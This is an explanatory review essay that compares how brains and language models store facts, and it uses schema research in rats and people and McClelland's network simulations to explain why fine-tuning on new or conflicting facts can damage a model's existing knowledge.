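# Schema consistency and the risks of teaching language models facts after pretraining

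## Background: how brains and language models store facts

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The network stores much of its knowledge of the world across billions of numbers called weights. Developers can add to that knowledge by training the model further, but this can have side effects. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model many facts about invented places, such as that a town called Bergadena is in Greece, and the model began to get real cities such as Milan wrong. When the invented places had random codes for names, the training caused almost no harm.

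Human learning is uneven in a similar way. Someone who knows the map of Europe can place one more country on it after a single look, but they need many repetitions to learn a list of arbitrary word pairs, and learning a second list interferes with their memory of the first. Memory researchers have a fairly detailed explanation of why brains learn some facts easily while learning others disrupts existing knowledge. That explanation came partly from experiments on artificial networks, but it is still unclear how much of it applies to language models.

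### How a language model holds facts

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every signal from the layer before by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The network has no separate list of facts. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) describes the weights themselves as the network's knowledge.

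*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which a model reads "Michael Jordan" and combines the two names into one internal pattern that represents the person. Weights connect that pattern to others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", so activating the first pattern also activates the others. In this picture, a fact is a link from the pattern for a subject to the pattern for an answer.

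It is less certain where in the network the links sit. The usual candidates are the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports that these layers are widely believed to work as key-value memories, in which the pattern for the subject is the key and the layer returns the associated information as the value. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that this depends on the model family. The early feed-forward layers mattered most for recalling facts in GPT-type models, while in Qwen-type models it was the early attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, warn against picturing isolated slots, because the network combines and refines the output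 of many layers before an answer appears. This makes it harder to change one fact without changing anything else.

### Teaching a model after pretraining

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, a very large training run on general text. Post-training is all the training that follows. The standard post-training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. They often want only to teach a way of responding, but the examples also contain facts, whether or not the developers meant to teach them.

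Knowledge editing has the narrower aim of altering the weights so that one chosen fact changes and the rest stay the same. Researchers judge an edit by whether it holds when the question is reworded, leaves unrelated answers unchanged and lasts. Continual learning means repeatedly adding knowledge to the same model without losing what it learned before. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the simplest form of this by training a Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts one at a time, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. When the training text merely repeated each fact, the final model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen. Better training text improved this a great deal, but the model was still wrong more than half the time.

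One reason to teach a model facts after pretraining is that pretraining ends on a particular date. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page from the AI company Anthropic, defines a model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for the whole current range, including the flagship Claude Fable 5.2, so in December 2026 those models cannot be relied on to know, from their weights alone, what happened in the autumn. Another reason is that private documents, such as a hospital's procedures or a firm's contracts, never appeared in the public text that pretraining draws on. Finally, some of what a model learned was wrong from the start or has gone out of date, and needs correcting.

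A model can use such facts without storing them in its weights. A user can paste them into the prompt, where they last until the conversation ends, or a developer can keep them in an external store that the system searches when it gets a question. Like ordinary use of a model, both methods leave the weights unchanged.

### Complementary learning systems

The brain theory starts from HM, a patient whom Scoville and Milner described in 1957. Surgery had removed large parts of HM's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and of the tissue around it. HM kept normal intelligence and apparently normal memories of the distant past, but had profound difficulty remembering anything that happened after the operation and had also lost memories of the weeks and months before it. Later studies of similar patients found that the lost period can reach back 15 years or more. In rats it covers days or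 weeks. In two experiments, animals with hippocampal damage within a day of learning performed at chance, while animals with later damage did much better. The memory must have changed in between, through a process called consolidation, in which a recent memory becomes stable and stops depending on the hippocampus.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed an explanation of what happens in that interval and why it exists. Their theory, complementary learning systems (CLS), describes two systems that learn at different speeds. The neocortex, the brain's large outer sheet, holds general knowledge in the connections between its neurons, and each experience changes those connections only a little. The hippocampus changes fast. It stores a compressed version of an event as a sparse pattern, in which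 few neurons are active, so even similar events share few of them. A fragment of the event can later trigger recall of the whole.

During rest and sleep, and whenever a person recalls an event, the hippocampus reactivates the event's pattern of activity and sends it back to the neocortex. Each repetition of this process, called replay, slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, until it can produce the memory unaided. When the theory appeared, the direct evidence for replay came from sleeping rats, in which hippocampal cells that had fired together during exploration did so again. Kumaran and colleagues later described replay running about twenty times faster than the original experience. They also described experiments in which disrupting the bursts of activity that carry replay impaired memory consolidation in rats.

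If the memory ends up in the neocortex anyway, why not write it there at once? McClelland and colleagues based their answer on catastrophic interference, a failure of artificial networks that McCloskey and Cohen had reported in 1989. Interference is the loss of older knowledge through learning something new, and it is catastrophic when the loss is abrupt and severe.

McCloskey and Cohen tested a neural network with a task borrowed from psychology. People learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as locomotive–banana. After learning the second list, they still recall more than half of the first. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got any item on the second right. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the problem, describes a companion experiment on arithmetic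 in which the network lost its "ones" addition sums in the same way. Ratcliff independently reached the same conclusion in 1990.

Word lists are arbitrary, so McClelland and colleagues repeated the test with organised knowledge. They used a small network, designed by David Rumelhart, that had learned which of eight plants and animals can fly, swim, grow and so on. Then they taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but not fly. When they trained it only on penguins, it learned the new facts quickly but began to attribute the penguin's abilities to all animals and, to some extent, even to plants. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, a method called interleaving, learning was much slower but did very little damage to the network's existing knowledge. In the theory, replay does the same for the neocortex by presenting the new memory a little at a time among other experiences.

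Slowness has a purpose of its own here. McClelland and colleagues illustrate it with a simple learning rule for the weight *w* between two units:

Δ*w* = ε(*a*₁*a*₂ − *w*)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activities of the two units in the current experience, and ε, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. At ε = 1 the latest experience replaces everything before it. At ε = 0.01 it counts for one hundredth, and the weight becomes a running average over a long past, which a learner needs in order to capture what is generally true of the world. A small ε also helps in networks with many layers, because changing one weight alters the effect of changing the others.

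Engineers can reduce interference by giving every item its own separate pattern, but then the network can't apply what it learns about one item to similar ones. Learning about robins helps it with sparrows only because the two patterns overlap. That overlap also lets new learning damage old knowledge, which is why the brain has two stores, according to the 1995 account.

### What model weights are compared with

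In nearly every version of the analogy, a language model's weights correspond to the neocortex. The weights change in small steps over a very large, well-mixed set of examples, and similar things get similar internal patterns. Writers disagree about what corresponds to the hippocampus. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) identifies it with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up information from its prompt. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) identifies it with external memory systems, but argues that these systems lack a counterpart to the neocortex because they have no way to move stored experience into the weights.

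The resemblance between brains and language models is functional. Salehjahromi and colleagues object to calling any component an artificial hippocampus merely because it takes part in retrieval, and they point out that language models have no lived episodes to remember. The comparison is therefore a hypothesis, but it leads to specific predictions. If weights behave like the neocortex of the theory, fine-tuning only on new facts should damage related knowledge, as in the penguin drill, and mixing in old material should limit the damage. Facts that fit what the model already knows should be easy to add. The network in the penguin drill had learned only eight plants and animals, so it is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights, and these predictions have to be tested on language models themselves.

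### Hallucination and confabulation

The damage usually shows up as a fluent false statement, which AI researchers call a hallucination. The term can include false answers about things the model never knew, but Kaplan and colleagues use it only for forgetting, when a model wrongly answers a question that it answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Some writers prefer the medical term "confabulation" for that second case. A confabulation is a false memory that fills a gap, produced without intent to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage, who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When asked how he came to have four children, he said they were adopted. He was sincere, and the second answer was a reasonable inference from the first. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, question "hallucination" as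 a metaphor for what models do and propose "confabulation" instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the term more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they vary between runs of the same question.

### Consistent, novel and conflicting facts

A schema is an organised body of knowledge in which each item has a defined place, so that new items can fit into it. *To update or to create?*, a review of the brain research, gives the example of the "research talk", which academics have attended often enough to know what comes next. *Commentary: Knowledge Acquisition during Exam Preparation Improves Memory and Modulates Memory Formation* (James and Cairney, 2017), a response to another group's study, gives the example of school geography, which makes each further country easier to learn.

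A consistent fact adds to a schema without altering or extending its structure. For example, after training on robins and canaries, Rumelhart's network could correctly answer what sparrows have and can do once it had learned only that a sparrow is a bird, with the old examples mixed into the training. The 1995 paper predicted that the neocortex would take up the shared parts of an experience most easily, but later experiments on rats suggested that this can happen far faster than the theory had allowed.

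A novel fact is one that the learner does not know and that contradicts nothing it knows. It may or may not fit a schema. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) made novel facts by rewriting real ones, for example by changing "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" to "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". A conflicting fact contradicts something the learner already holds. For example, "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English" contradicts the original fact about her. Conflicting facts can be true. When Pluto lost its status as a planet, the new fact contradicted what people had learned, and Clemente and colleagues note that people coped by keeping both facts, each with its date.

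In their experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old and small models by current standards, novel facts left most of the models' earlier knowledge intact, while conflicting facts badly damaged even unrelated knowledge. Those results suggest that Bergadena should have been harmless, because it was a new name and contradicted nothing. But it did cause damage, while the equally new random codes caused almost none. Unlike the codes, Bergadena looked like the name of a real city. Being new, being similar to something known and contradicting something known are separate properties, and a fact can have any combination of them.

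Some facts don't fit neatly into one category. For example, O'Neill and colleagues invented a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. No model has learned anything about Zorvathine that this could contradict, so the fact is strictly novel, but it breaks a rule about how metals behave. Similarly, McClelland and colleagues called the penguin facts inconsistent with the network's existing knowledge, although the network had never been trained on penguins.

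## What memory experiments show about facts that fit prior knowledge

In the 1995 theory, the neocortex learns slowly so that new memories do not damage old ones. *Schemas and memory consolidation* (Tse, Langston and colleagues, 2007) did the most to challenge this theory. It reported experiments in which rats dug for flavoured food. A rat's memory of a new fact could stop depending on the hippocampus within two days, provided the rat already had a schema that the fact fitted.

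### Rats that learned where flavours belong

The arena was a square, 1.6 metres on each side, with a start box at each edge and six small wells of sand. At the start of a trial, the rat ate a pellet of one flavour in a start box. It could then get more of that food by digging in the one well that contained it. Each of the six flavours, which included banana and bacon, was always in the same well. The rats began each session from a different box so that they could not memorise a route, and the sand contained ground-up pellets of all six flavours so that they could not find the food by smell. When the researchers left out the pellet in the start box, the rats' choices were no better than chance.

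The 18 rats had one try at each flavour per session, with two days between sessions. They performed above chance from the tenth session on and took about a month to learn the full set. The researchers argued that by then the rats had combined the six facts into a map of the arena with a flavour at each place, and that it should be easy to add another flavour to such a map.

To test this, the researchers closed two wells, opened two others nearby and put a new flavour in each. Every rat got a single rewarded trial with each new flavour. A day later, with no food in the wells, the rats dug mostly in the right place. In an earlier experiment, rats had learned new pairs of flavour and place every day and so could never build a stable map. Their memory of each pair faded over 90 minutes.

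Two days after the new learning, the researchers destroyed about 90% of the hippocampus in ten of the rats and gave the other eight a sham operation. After recovering, the ten rats still knew the original flavours, though less well than the sham group, and they remembered the two new ones equally well. The memories must therefore have been outside the hippocampus, probably in the neocortex. But the ten rats could not learn another two flavours, which the sham group learned in one trial each as before, so learning a new pair still required the hippocampus.

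When the researchers moved the rats to a second arena in a different room, with new flavours and a new layout, the intact rats learned about as slowly as they had the first time. If they had simply become good at this kind of puzzle, they should have learned quickly there too.

The researchers used a new group of rats to narrow down when a memory stops depending on the hippocampus. Rats that lost the hippocampus three hours after learning a new pair performed at chance when tested on it later, while rats that lost it after 48 hours remembered the pair well. The training was scheduled so that the three-hour group was unlikely to sleep before surgery. The result is therefore compatible with sleep contributing to the change, but it does not separate the effect of sleep from that of the passage of time.

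The last experiment tested whether the schema itself was responsible. Nine rats trained in two rooms over the same period. In one room, each flavour kept its place. In the other, the flavours and places stayed the same, but the researchers changed the pairings every two sessions. The rats then had one trial with each of two new flavours in each room, and a day later they remembered only those from the room with stable pairings. They had trained extensively in both rooms, and a difference in motivation is unlikely to explain the result because they ran to the correct wells equally fast in both. Tse and colleagues called the training in the second room "inconsistent", but the new pairs there were novel facts with no schema to join, and they did not contradict anything the rats had reliably learned.

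The rats took a month to build the schema, about as long as researchers had thought consolidation takes. Tse and colleagues speculated that the slow growth of connections in the neocortex might happen while the schema forms, before the new fact arrives. The neocortex would then build structure slowly but could quickly store new facts that fit it. In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, McClelland (2013) used the same network that had learned about penguins to reproduce several features of the rat finding, which had seemed to challenge the 1995 theory.

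### The neocortex during learning

The hippocampus might have passed the new pairs to the neocortex gradually over those two days, or the neocortex might have started to store them at once. To find out which, Tse, Takeuchi and colleagues measured the expression of two genes, Zif268 and Arc, which switch on in neurons after the kind of activity that changes their connections (*Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex*, 2011).

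After 17 sessions of ordinary training, each rat had one critical session. One group saw only the six original pairs, another saw four of them and then two new pairs, and a third saw six new flavours in six new places. The researchers left a three-hour gap before the last two trials so that proteins from the earlier trials could decline, and collected the brains about 90 minutes after those last trials. *Brain region networks for the assimilation of new associative memory into a schema*, a later re-analysis of the data, reports seven rats in each group and seven more that stayed in their cages for comparison. In a test five minutes before the end, the rats with two new pairs remembered what they had learned, but the rats with six new pairs did not.

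Rats that learned pairs fitting the map showed a large rise in gene activity in the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region of neocortex near the midline at the front of the brain. Detailed counts from the same work, reported in the doctoral thesis *Schema and Memory Consolidation* (Tse, 2010), vary by gene. For the gene Arc, the rats that added two pairs had higher counts in the prelimbic cortex than every other group. For Zif268, their counts were higher than those of the new-map group and the caged rats, but not significantly higher than those of the rats that only revisited old pairs.

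In the hippocampus, Arc rose in both groups that learned something new, whether or not it fitted the map. Zif268 showed no reliable differences there. If the Arc counts are a good guide, the hippocampus responds to anything new, while the prelimbic cortex responds most to new things the rat can connect with what it knows.

Gene activity might accompany learning without contributing to it, so Tse also infused drugs into the prelimbic cortex. One drug blocked NMDA receptors, which neurons need to strengthen their connections. Rats that received it shortly before seeing new pairs had no memory of them the next day, but the drug did not stop rats from recalling pairs they already knew. A second drug blocked AMPA receptors, which carry ordinary fast signals between neurons, and disrupted both learning and recall. When Tse infused the second drug into a part of the neocortex that processes touch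 from the whiskers, the rats learned new pairs normally, even at a dose that slowed them when they crossed a gap by touch.

The neocortex was already changing while the rat learned, and it needed to change for the memory to last. The hippocampus was also necessary, which suggests that the two regions record a fact that fits prior knowledge in parallel. In Alzforum's *Research Brief* on the 2011 paper, Richard Morris, who led the research, asked what different kinds of information the two regions hold and why the brain would be organised that way. The experiments did not answer these questions. In the re-analysis, gene counts in the hippocampus and the midline neocortex rose and fell together most closely in the rats that were adding pairs to a known map. But the groups were small, and the pattern depended on combining the counts for the two genes. Analysing each gene separately gave different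 results.

### Fast learning in other laboratories

*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (Bhattarai and Dragoi, 2026) reports a similar speed-up in an experiment at Yale with a different apparatus. Rats learned to match six flavours to the ends of six arms of a maze, which took 30 days of training spread over six to eight weeks. The researchers then replaced three of the flavours with new ones, later the other three, and finally all six at once. The rats had needed about 16 sessions to learn the original pairs, but they learned new pairs in an average of 1.08 sessions.

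In this maze, the rats had three tries at each pair per session, whereas the Edinburgh experiments showed learning from a single trial. The rats mostly chose at chance during the session in which they first met the new flavours. After resting or sleeping in a box, they returned to the maze and did well on all the new pairs together. This fast learning disappeared when the researchers used electrical stimulation during the rest to disrupt ripples, the bursts of hippocampal activity during which replay occurs.

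The Yale experiment also suggests what the schema contained. The rats learned quickly even when every flavour was new, as long as the food stayed in the same six places. When the researchers hid the walls of the room behind black curtains, the rats' performance fell to chance even on pairs they knew. The map of places seems to have mattered more than any particular flavour, which would explain why the Edinburgh rats that faced new flavours in new places could not learn them in a day. The new pairs in both laboratories were also more than additions to what the rats knew, because each new flavour replaced an old one that the rat had learned to expect in the same place or nearby.

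The Yale study supports the claim that a schema speeds up learning. Its evidence that the memories also moved quickly to the neocortex comes from recordings of neurons in both regions. The more direct evidence, that rats kept a two-day-old memory after losing the hippocampus, comes from 16 animals in the two Edinburgh experiments. A group in Hong Kong also concluded, in *Astrocytes in CA1 modulate schema establishment in the hippocampal-cortical neuron network*, that old memories speed up new learning only if rats have an established network across the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex, another midline area.

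### Fitting and surprising events in people

In people, a good fit with prior knowledge helps even with finger movements. Reverberi, Dolfen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory*, taught 60 volunteers to press eight keys in a repeating order. The next day, the volunteers practised a new order in which two of the keys had swapped places. They were in two groups, which made the same looping series of movements but started at different points in it. As a result, three quarters of the keys kept their old positions for one group, compared with only one in eight for the other. The group that kept most of the old positions performed better.

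But people also remember things that clash with what they expect, such as a tomato in a handbag. Van Kesteren and colleagues proposed a model called SLIMM ("schema-linked interactions between medial prefrontal and medial temporal lobes") to explain both effects. The medial temporal lobe contains the hippocampus.

In SLIMM, a schema is a set of patterns in the neocortex that are active together and reinforce each other. When a new event matches a schema well, the medial prefrontal cortex detects this and suppresses the medial temporal lobe. The neocortex then quickly learns the parts that fit and largely ignores the rest. When an event contradicts the schema, the prediction error triggers the hippocampus to store a snapshot of the whole scene, including details that seem irrelevant, because any of them might explain why the prediction failed. For example, if a blue handbag turns out to contain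 a tomato, the color might matter, because blue handbags may differ from others.

An event that neither fits prior knowledge nor clashes with it gets neither kind of help, so the model predicts that memory follows a U-shaped curve. People should remember events that fit very well or clash strongly better than those in between.

SLIMM goes further than the rat results by proposing that the neocortex can learn without the hippocampus when new information fits prior knowledge. Some patients with hippocampal damage have learned new associations by relying on what they already knew. But the Edinburgh rats, which had a well-developed schema, learned no new pairs after losing the hippocampus.

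Greve, Cooper and colleagues (2018) tested the U-shaped curve in *Knowledge Is Power*, using schemas they created in the laboratory. Participants saw two groups of objects, such as two umbrellas above three shoes, and judged which group was worth more. One kind of object was worth twice as much as the other, and participants had to work out which from feedback. In the main version of the task, each pair of objects appeared four times in different numbers. For some pairs, the same object was always worth more, so the fourth trial fitted what the participant had learned. For others, the values reversed on the fourth trial, which made that trial a surprise. For the rest, the values reversed every time, so there was nothing stable to learn.

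Participants then had to say whether they had seen an exact combination before, such as two umbrellas with three shoes. Knowing which object was more valuable could not help them guess the numbers. Across four experiments, they remembered both the fitting and the surprising trials better than the unrelated ones, as SLIMM predicts. Memory for the fitting trials benefited from processes that took place after participants had seen them. Participants remembered surprising trials better even when they were tested on details unrelated to the rule, as expected if they had stored a snapshot of the whole event.

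The rule about umbrellas is a very simple schema built up over a few trials, and studies that use everyday knowledge have given more mixed results. Van Kesteren and colleagues showed people objects next to scenes and found that memory improved with fit. People remembered chalk with a classroom best, a pen with a taxi rank less well, and a soup ladle with a tennis court worst. This is possibly because people can use a schema to search their memory. Someone who sees the chalk again can think of places where chalk belongs, come up with "classroom" and recognise the picture. This strategy doesn't help with the soup ladle, so the advantage it gives to pairs that fit could hide any benefit of surprise.

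Quent and colleagues avoided this problem by placing objects around a virtual reality kitchen and then having people choose between locations that were equally plausible for each object, so they could not answer from general knowledge of kitchens. The results followed the U-shaped curve, but people reported vividly recollecting both expected and unexpected locations, whereas SLIMM predicts that expected things should merely feel familiar.

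Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 138 people in four experiments in *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*. They showed participants a scene, then the same scene with an object in it, and asked them to rate the object from highly expected to highly surprising. For example, a lion sculpture was expected in a museum and surprising in a convenience store. Across participants, the same objects appeared in both kinds of setting, so a difference in memory could not come from some objects being more striking than others.

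When the test asked only whether people had seen an object before, they did better on expected objects and showed no advantage for surprising ones. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that people were again using their knowledge of the scenes to search for the answer. A second test measured source memory, or memory for the circumstances of an event, by asking whether each object had been expected or surprising when people saw it. The results followed a U-shaped curve, which only partly matched SLIMM, because the model predicts an advantage only for surprising events on this kind of test. The researchers suggest that people mentally label an event as expected or surprising and later recall the label, relying on general knowledge when the label is weak.

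Persaud, Macias and Bonawitz (2025), in *Expectation-[in]congruence differentially impacts recall and recognition of object features*, also found that the effect of expectations depended on the type of test. They showed people drawings of familiar objects in different colours. A banana might be typical yellow, a slightly orange yellow or purple, while a shirt had no expected colour. In the recall task, participants reproduced the colour on a colour wheel, and in the recognition task they identified it. A difference between the two tasks would be expected if people search for a colour by starting from the usual one, since that would help them recall a yellow banana but not a purple one.

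Overall, the evidence supports an advantage for surprising events when the test prevents people from working out the answer from general knowledge, but it does not support every part of SLIMM. It does rule out the simple claim that people remember things better the more they fit what they already know. In Greve's experiments, people had the worst memory for trials that had no schema to relate to, so a single event can be easier to remember when it conflicts with a schema than when no schema applies.

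People can remember a conflicting fact without readily accepting it as general knowledge. For example, someone can vividly remember a lion sculpture in a convenience store without changing their idea of what such stores sell. In a brain with two memory systems, the hippocampus can keep the exception as a single event while the neocortex keeps the general pattern. The experiments also mainly measured memory for the new event, whereas the problem with conflicting facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J was damage to the models' existing knowledge.

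### False memories that fit

Prior knowledge makes facts that fit it easier to learn, but it can also lead people to remember things they were never told. Frederic Bartlett, the British psychologist who brought the idea of schemas into memory research in 1932, asked English readers to retell an unfamiliar Native American story. Over repeated retellings, they changed it to fit what they knew, for instance by turning canoes into boats.

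Brewer and Treyens later found the same kind of error when they tested people's memory of a real room, a graduate student's office. People remembered objects that belong in an office better than objects that do not, but some also reported books, which the room did not contain. Similarly, after studying a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", many people confidently recall "sleep", which was not on the list.

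If an experiment counts only correct answers, guessing may explain some of the apparent memory advantage for things that fit prior knowledge. Someone who assumes that an office contains a desk and books can correctly report the desk without remembering it, and will wrongly report books if there were none. Greve's test ruled out such guessing by asking about numbers that participants could not work out from a rule. Yacoby's test included new objects that also fitted one of the scenes, so participants who answered "seen before" to every plausible object would make errors.

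The influence of a schema can also grow while knowledge of the schema itself fades. In *Schematic memories develop quickly, but are not expressed unless necessary*, people learned the locations of images, which were arranged in a pattern based on category. Over time, their knowledge of the pattern declined when tested on its own, but the pattern increasingly influenced where they remembered individual images. The participants learned everything in one compact session, which may be why their knowledge of the pattern did not last as it had in some earlier studies.

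In 2024, Spens and Burgess proposed a computer model of memory that could explain such distortions. In their model, the hippocampus replays experiences, which trains a network in the neocortex to generate similar ones. Recall is then partly reconstruction, because the network fills in details the brain did not store, usually with typical ones. The model treats remembering and imagining as closely related, so the same process produces both accurate memories and plausible errors.

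People who confabulate often mistake an idea that comes to mind for a memory, an error that healthy people usually notice. Clinicians see this particularly after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the midline region that, according to SLIMM, handles information that fits prior knowledge. A common explanation is that this area normally helps check whether something that comes to mind belongs to the event in question. Without that check, an old memory or a reasonable guess can feel like the right answer. Henry, the man with frontal brain damage, falsely said that his children were adopted, which fitted his belief that he had married only months before.

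## Why a neural network learns a fitting fact faster

McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, returned to the small network from the original penguin test to explain how the Edinburgh rats could learn new flavours so quickly. In 1995, McClelland and colleagues had tested the network only with the penguin, which conflicted with what it had already learned. This time McClelland also taught it animals that were consistent with its earlier learning. The network learned these animals quickly and with little damage to what it had learned before, using the same design and learning rate as for the penguin.

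### Trout, cardinals and penguins

David Rumelhart's network has one input unit for each of eight living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, salmon and sunfish) and one for each of four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). Switching on "canary" and "can" sends signals through two intermediate layers to 36 output units. The network should then turn on the outputs for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" and leave the rest off. Pairing each living thing with each relation gives 32 training examples.

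The signal from an item first reaches eight representation units, and the pattern across these units is the network's internal description of the item. This pattern then combines with the relation in a layer of 15 hidden units, which feed the output units. Only the canary uses the connections from the "canary" input to the representation units, but all items share the connections after that.

McClelland trained the network with backpropagation, which is still the standard method for deep networks. After each example, the program works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, calculates how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through all the examples, the network's knowledge resembled a schema that separated plants from animals, birds from fish and trees from flowers.

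McClelland then added a ninth input unit for a new animal and taught the network what the animal is and what it can do. The trout is a fish that can swim, the cardinal is a bird that can fly, and the penguin, as before, is a bird that can swim. Each new animal was taught in a separate run that started from the same trained network.

When the network trained only on the new animal, it learned the trout and the cardinal very quickly, and its answers about the four known animals hardly changed. It needed many more presentations to learn the penguin, and doing so again considerably damaged its knowledge of the known animals. Interleaving limited the damage, as it had in 1995, but slowed learning even for the trout and the cardinal. Once the network had learned what a trout is and can do, it also correctly inferred what a trout looks like and what body parts it has (McClelland, McNaughton and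 Lampinen, 2020, *Integration of new information in memory*).

McClelland measured the difference in learning speed in a second simulation, modelled on the Tse group's experiment on gene activity in rats' brains. In some runs, he trained the network on a trout or a cardinal along with two animals it had already learned. In others, he trained it on three made-up things that combined properties in impossible ways. One of them, xyzzx, was both a plant and a fish, and it could grow, move and sing.

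The learning rate was the same in all the runs. Over five epochs, the average error on the most relevant output units fell 42% for the trout and the cardinal, from .81 to .47, and about 4% for the made-up things, from .862 to .825.

### Error signals that add up

The learning rate determines how far a single error moves a connection. Progress over many examples also depends on whether the errors push in the same direction. They do for the trout, since "a trout is a fish" and "a trout can swim" both move the network's internal pattern for the trout towards those for the salmon and the sunfish.

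For the penguin, "is a bird" pushes the pattern towards the robin and the canary, while "can swim" pushes it towards the fish. The two adjustments partly cancel out, and the penguin slowly acquires a pattern somewhere between a bird's and a fish's. The conflict is worse for the xyzzx, because a single training example pushes its pattern towards both a plant and a fish.

McClelland calculated an efficiency index for the connections into the representation units by dividing their net change over the five epochs by the summed sizes of the individual changes. An index of 1 means that every adjustment went in the same direction, and an index near 0 means that the adjustments nearly cancelled out. The index was .93 in the runs with the trout or the cardinal and .27 in the runs with the made-up things.

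The damage was small for a related reason. To learn about the trout, the network mainly has to connect a new input to an internal pattern it already uses for fish. It does this mostly by changing the trout's own input connections, which no other item uses, so the error disappears before the shared connections have changed much.

To check that these connections were enough, McClelland froze every connection except those from the new input unit. After 20 epochs, every output for the trout was closer to the right value than to the wrong one, and the results for the cardinal were similar. The penguin and the made-up things did not reach this point even after 100 epochs. The network had no internal pattern that would produce "bird" and "swim" together, so it could only learn the penguin by changing connections that the other animals also used. According to the 2020 paper, these changes cause the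 network to classify fish as birds and to output that birds cannot fly.

The freezing test also shows that changes to the shared connections help the network learn even facts that fit. With these connections frozen, the network took longer to learn the trout, and some of its outputs were only roughly right. When the connections are free to change, they shift slightly, and the network treats similar animals as a little more trout-like. Interleaving cancels out these small shifts, which is why it slows the learning of the trout as well.

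The fast learning also requires a trained network. McClelland presented the canary, the salmon and the sunfish to a network with random connections, and over five epochs the connections into its representation units hardly changed, even though the animals were as consistent with one another as before. An error signal reaches the earlier connections by passing backwards through the later ones, and small random connections transmit it weakly and incoherently. In another version, McClelland kept the trained connections in the middle of the network but attached new, random ones at both ends. Again there was little change, so internal structure is not much help if the network cannot yet link new facts to it.

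The connections into the output units changed more in the runs with made-up things than in those with the trout and the cardinal. McClelland considers this a possible flaw in the model, because every item depends on those connections and the neocortex seems better protected. Rats in an unfamiliar arena showed little sign of change in the neocortex. A third model, which did not use backpropagation, had some of this protection. It had a five-by-five grid of inputs and five units that competed to respond. Only the winning unit's connections changed, by an amount that depended on how strongly it responded. McClelland trained the model on horizontal rows and then switched to vertical columns. The unfamiliar columns activated the units only weakly, so the connections changed little at first, and the model kept responding well to rows for a while.

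McClelland concluded that calling the neocortex a slow learner is misleading, and proposed "prior-knowledge dependent" instead. In the revised theory, only information that does not fit existing knowledge needs interleaving.

That conclusion comes from a very easy case. Both of the trout's facts were also true of the salmon and the sunfish, and the simulated trout had no property of its own, so the network learned something like a new word for a familiar thing. McClelland acknowledges that this is perhaps among the easiest things to learn, and that the rats may have had a similar advantage because their new wells were very close to old ones. Most new facts fit existing knowledge only in part, and the trout test does not show what happens to the part that does not fit.

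### Splitting knowledge into dimensions

To explain why a neural network learns a fitting fact faster, McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) used the theory in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). The theory applies to deep linear networks, which have at least one layer between input and output, and in which each unit passes on only a weighted sum of the signals it receives. Although the extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, they make it learn very differently, with the long plateaus and sudden improvements of more realistic networks, as *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had already shown.

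In the 2020 version, the network must produce the properties of eight living things: a sparrow, a hawk, a salmon, a sunfish, an oak, a maple, a rose and a daisy. This knowledge fits in a table with a row for each item and a column for each property. A cell contains 1 if the item has the property and 0 otherwise.

A method called singular value decomposition splits such a table *M* into a sum of simpler tables, or dimensions:

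*M* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each dimension, *u* is a list with one number for each item, and *v* is a list with one number for each property. Multiplying *u* by *v*ᵀ, which is *v* written as a row, gives a table in which each cell is an item's number times a property's number. The singular value *s* is the strength of the dimension, and its square is the amount of variation in the original table that the dimension accounts for. The method extracts the strongest dimension first, then the strongest in what is left, and so on.

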